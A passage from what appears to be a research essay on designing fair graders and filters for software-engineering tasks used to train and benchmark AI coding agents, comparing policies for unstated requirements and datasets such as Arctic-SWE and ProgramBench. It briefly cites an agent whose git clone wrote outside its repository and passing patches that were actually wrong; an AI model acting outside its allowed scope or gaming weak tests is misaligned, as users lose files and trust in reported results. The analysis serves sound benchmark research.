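| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |

The differences are small, and individual runs overlap on each benchmark. But when the two benchmarks are averaged, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the original ones. Part of the gain may come from the hard tasks in the audited set, which a good solution could actually pass. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of removing misleading rewards.

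### Five places to draw the line

The simplest policy is to grade only what the prompt states. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) follows this policy when selecting training examples, by having an agent write tests only for the interfaces and behaviour in the prompt. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) comes close, building the instructions and the grader from the same material wherever possible, such as the official tests for the Lua programming language. A reviewer can check such a task by comparing the prompt with the tests, and a model doesn't have to infer unstated requirements.

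The main problem is that a model trained this way has no incentive to open the contribution guide. Adding missing details to the prompt can also give away the solution. In dvc-4005, the test calls an internal class directly, so the repaired prompt had to name that class, which also revealed where the fix belonged. With the repaired prompt, the untrained model's successes rose from none to seven out of eight.

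A second policy is to grade what the prompt states and what the repository settles, provided the task's author can cite the evidence. This rewards the investigation a good engineer would do, and someone else can check the citation. It also takes more work. Zhang and colleagues' audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model fees, excluding some of the agents' runs. A harder problem is that the evidence can be inconclusive. In MONAI-2454, a user reports that a conversion tool mishandles arrays without dimensions and illustrates the cause with the integer 2. The hidden test also tries a plain integer. One model classified that check as beyond the report, while the other classified it as covered by the user's explanation.

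The third policy uses agreement among capable models, as *TestJack* does to decide whether a requirement is inferable. It needs no theory of what is reasonable, and it adapts as models improve. In training, however, it is circular. If most models overlook a requirement, the grader stops checking it, and training never corrects the omission. If most models share an arbitrary habit, the grader can end up requiring it.

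Another option is to score conventions separately from function. *SWE-Gate* (2026) does this for engineering constraints that it describes in words. Each task has one test for the repair, another for the constraint, and a sample patch that passes the first and fails the second. Separate scores distinguish a model that can't fix bugs from one that doesn't follow rules, but task designers still have to decide which conventions are fair to test.

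Giving conventions a small weight may not help either. Suppose all eight attempts fix the bug and earn 1 point, and one earns another 0.1 for matching an arbitrary name. The average is now 1.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight. A builder who wants a mild preference for a convention needs a formula that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

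Finally, a task can let the agent ask. This suits decisions that belong to the user, but the agent has to recognize when a question is needed. *Asking What Matters* removed information from SWE-Gym prompts and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask for it. After the first stage of training, the model often asked generic questions or asked about details that were still in the prompt. The paper then used reinforcement learning to address both habits.

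The table applies the five policies to requirements from earlier examples: the scikit-learn warning, Jinja's changelog, the IDs in Zhu and colleagues' web service, and the git clone that reached outside its folder.

| Policy | Exact deprecation message | Changelog entry | String or integer IDs | No writing outside the repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only what the prompt states | Don't test | Don't test | Accept both | Don't test |
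| Add what cited repository evidence settles | Don't test the wording | Test that an entry exists | Test if the closest endpoints agree | No existing code to cite, so this needs a rule about obvious harm |
| Grade what most capable models do | Don't test, unless most have memorized it | Probably don't test, since agents often omit it | Require the majority's choice, even if it is only a habit | Don't test, since both models overlooked it |
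| Score conventions separately | Leave it out, since it is still arbitrary | A good fit | A good fit if there is clear precedent | A poor fit, since serious harm should fail the task |
| Let the agent ask | A sensible agent wouldn't ask | Asking wastes the user's time | Worth asking if the endpoints conflict | Fails if the agent doesn't notice the risk |

The second policy seems the best starting point for training. It excludes the warning text and includes the changelog entry, and whether it includes IDs depends on the evidence. Its gap in the last column is fairly easy to fill with a rule from *SWE-sweep*, which also accepts bugs that would be wrong in any program, such as crashes, endless loops and unintended deletion of user data. *SWE-sweep* applies this rule cautiously, and only two of its 4,068 bugs depend on it alone. The git clone arguably qualifies because checking out an old snapshot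 could overwrite a user's notes.

Dropping a task when the evidence is inconclusive usually does little harm, but a builder who drops every debatable task will gradually return to grading only what the prompt states. Debatable tasks are often the ones that would teach a model to weigh precedents, so it would be better to keep those with clear citations and remove only the checks that lack them.

### What builders check

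Some published filters select tasks only by difficulty. *SWE-Master* keeps issues with both successful and failed attempts. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) starts from SWE-smith, a set of 59,136 tasks made by introducing bugs into real Python projects. It removes tasks with an empty prompt, a missing code branch or more than 200 tests, and then filters by difficulty. To keep the set from becoming too easy, it adds back 1,000 tasks on which all four attempts failed.

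In SWE-Gym, that last step would probably have restored many unfair tasks. SWE-smith may be less prone to this problem because its bugs break tests that previously passed, whereas SWE-Gym's tests come from the pull request that made the change.

*SWE-rebench* (2025) contains 21,336 tasks that a language model has labeled for the clarity of the issue and the correctness of the tests, including whether the tests rely too much on one implementation. Users decide whether to filter the tasks by these labels.

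*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter clarity filter, keeping a task only if three model judges all rated its issue adequate. The resulting 32,079 tasks cover 20 languages. A clear issue can still have an unfair test, as the pandas task shows. *SWE-rebench V2* flags overly restrictive tests in each task's metadata but leaves it to users to exclude them. Like SWE-bench Pro, it also supplies the names and signatures that the tests call, which prevents failures over a function's name but not over the wording of an error message.

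Checking whether the prompt agrees with the tests is harder than checking whether the prompt is clear. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a judge that does both and can explore the repository and run commands. Compared with human labels, different versions of the judge had F1 scores of 91% to 95% for clarity, but only 75% to 81% for agreement between prompt and tests. The version that scored highest on agreement also saw the reference patch. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, while results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same.

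In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), most judgments include an experiment in which an auditing agent writes plausible but wrong patches and checks whether the tests reject them. The agent also checks whether the prompt states what the tests require. Of 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual checks, 7,500 remained after this audit, including 1,233 whose prompts the agent had rewritten to add missing requirements.

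Those 1,233 are 7% of the tasks, far below the 55% that Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym. But the agent looked for missing requirements only after deciding that the tests checked what the issue required. It had already rejected 9,379 tasks because of their tests, and some of those probably contained arbitrary requirements too.

A model trained on the 7,500 accepted tasks outperformed one trained on 7,500 rejected tasks at all five points of comparison, which shows that the filter distinguishes better tasks from worse ones. The gap is probably larger than the benefit of filtering an ordinary dataset, which would contain both.

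Adding all missing requirements to the prompt removes the model's reason to search for them. *Arctic-SWE* generally moves its tasks toward this policy, while Zhang and colleagues let the prompt omit details that the model can determine from the repository.

The AI company Reflection tries to keep some requirements unstated. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge checks the graders of terminal tasks against requirements that are either explicit or "directly inferrable from the environment". If a task doesn't specify a file format, the grader has to accept a range of reasonable ones. Reflection also varies how much its generated prompts state, and the less specific versions omit requirements that a reader could easily infer from the context, the environment or common sense.

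In one example, an agent has to merge two branches of a project. The short version of the instructions requires it to preserve both features and leave a clean folder with passing tests. The long version also forbids rewriting the project's history or installing extra packages. An engineer would probably know not to rewrite shared history. The ban on packages is less obvious, so if a grader enforced it for the short version, the environment would need to contain some other evidence of the ban.

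Reflection also guards against hindsight in its repository tasks by having one judge list the requirements that follow from the prompt and starting code before it sees the hidden tests or reference patch. Reflection uses this list to find requirements that the tests miss. The list could also expose tests that require too much, since any check without a matching entry would need a justification.

### Tests that accept any working solution

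DeepSWE's tests are meant to accept any implementation of the requested behaviour. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the tests are handwritten and considers them the strongest of the official graders it examined across several benchmarks.

This approach doesn't remove every ambiguity from the prompts, as *TestJack*'s 29 underspecified tasks show. But the DeepSWE tests didn't check the ambiguous behaviour, so an agent that chose a different reasonable reading could still pass. Leaving an unclear point untested is often the simplest way to be fair.

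The tests still missed some behaviour they should have checked. *Veritas* removed one block of changes at a time from each reference patch and ran the tests on what remained. In 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches received full marks. Fairness didn't necessarily cause these gaps, because a test can accept any sensible name and still check every behaviour the prompt requests. But writing such a test takes more thought than copying the reference patch's output, and it is easy to leave something out.

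Evidence is mixed on how much such gaps matter in training. Zhang and colleagues found that 26% of the passing patches they examined were wrong. They added tests to 143 of the 512 tasks they audited. The new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a later sample, but there was no detectable change in benchmark scores. *Arctic-SWE* found the tests for 4,889 tasks too weak and strengthened them. The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in its first 350 steps.

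The larger gain may reflect the larger intervention, since *Arctic-SWE* strengthened every task in the comparison. The comparison was also between single runs, so some of the difference could be chance. But the result is a good reason not to solve the fairness problem by deleting checks indiscriminately. *Arctic-SWE* required each new check to follow from the issue or established public behaviour, which is close to the second policy.

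### Requirements an agent can discover by running a program

A task can also test exact details without stating them. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), an agent gets a working program and its user documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The agent can run the original program but can't read its code or use the internet. Hidden tests compare the behaviour of the two programs, so the agent can choose any programming language, structure or internal names.

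The documentation describes only part of the program's behaviour, so the agent has to run the program on an empty file to learn what it prints for one. Yang and colleagues compare this to a developer questioning a product manager, except that running the program always gives a complete answer. An exact error message is a fair requirement here because the agent can see it by running the right command.

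Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objects that obscure behaviour can still enter the tests, because the agent that wrote them could read the source code and the agents taking them can't. Suppose a program handles lines of exactly 4,096 characters differently. Someone who has read the code knows to test that length, but someone who can only run the program might have no good reason to try it. A check for undocumented commands and options wouldn't catch such a test.

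None of the nine models in the original May 2026 evaluation passed every test for any task. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved one task a week after the launch. The median task has 770 tests, so a low rate of complete solutions is weak evidence of whether any particular test is unfair.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 tasks with the same design and more quality checks. Vetto uses five models to write tests for each program, in up to 15 separate runs altogether, and then removes duplicates so that one behaviour doesn't count several times. Some agents look for faults, others repair them, and people make the final decisions.

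Vetto also recommends such tasks for training, because a reward based on the share of tests passed can give credit for partial progress. This partial credit worked badly in the *CodeLift* experiment described earlier. It may work better here because each test must fail on a dummy program, whereas most tests in an ordinary repository task already pass before the agent does anything.

The idea also applies to repository tasks when the agent can run existing code that shows the required behaviour. An agent could give Django's date widget an impossible date such as 30 February and see what it returns, or call the existing endpoints to learn their ID format. A hidden test could fairly require the new code to match. But no command in the scikit-learn snapshot would display the deprecation warning, because the developers hadn't written it yet.

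A task author could supply a working copy of the finished program, which would let the agent discover even the warning text. That would suit a request to translate a program into another language or replace an old system. For most new features it would be artificial, since a user who already had the finished version wouldn't need the agent.

Some repository tasks fall between these cases. In another moto task, moto-4846, a user reports that removing a permission that doesn't exist should raise an error, as it does on Amazon's service. The hidden test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource." The untrained model failed all eight attempts, then passed seven of eight after Zhang and colleagues added the message to the prompt. The wording probably comes from Amazon, so an engineer with an account could have found it by making the same request to the real service,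 but it was arbitrary for an agent without internet access.
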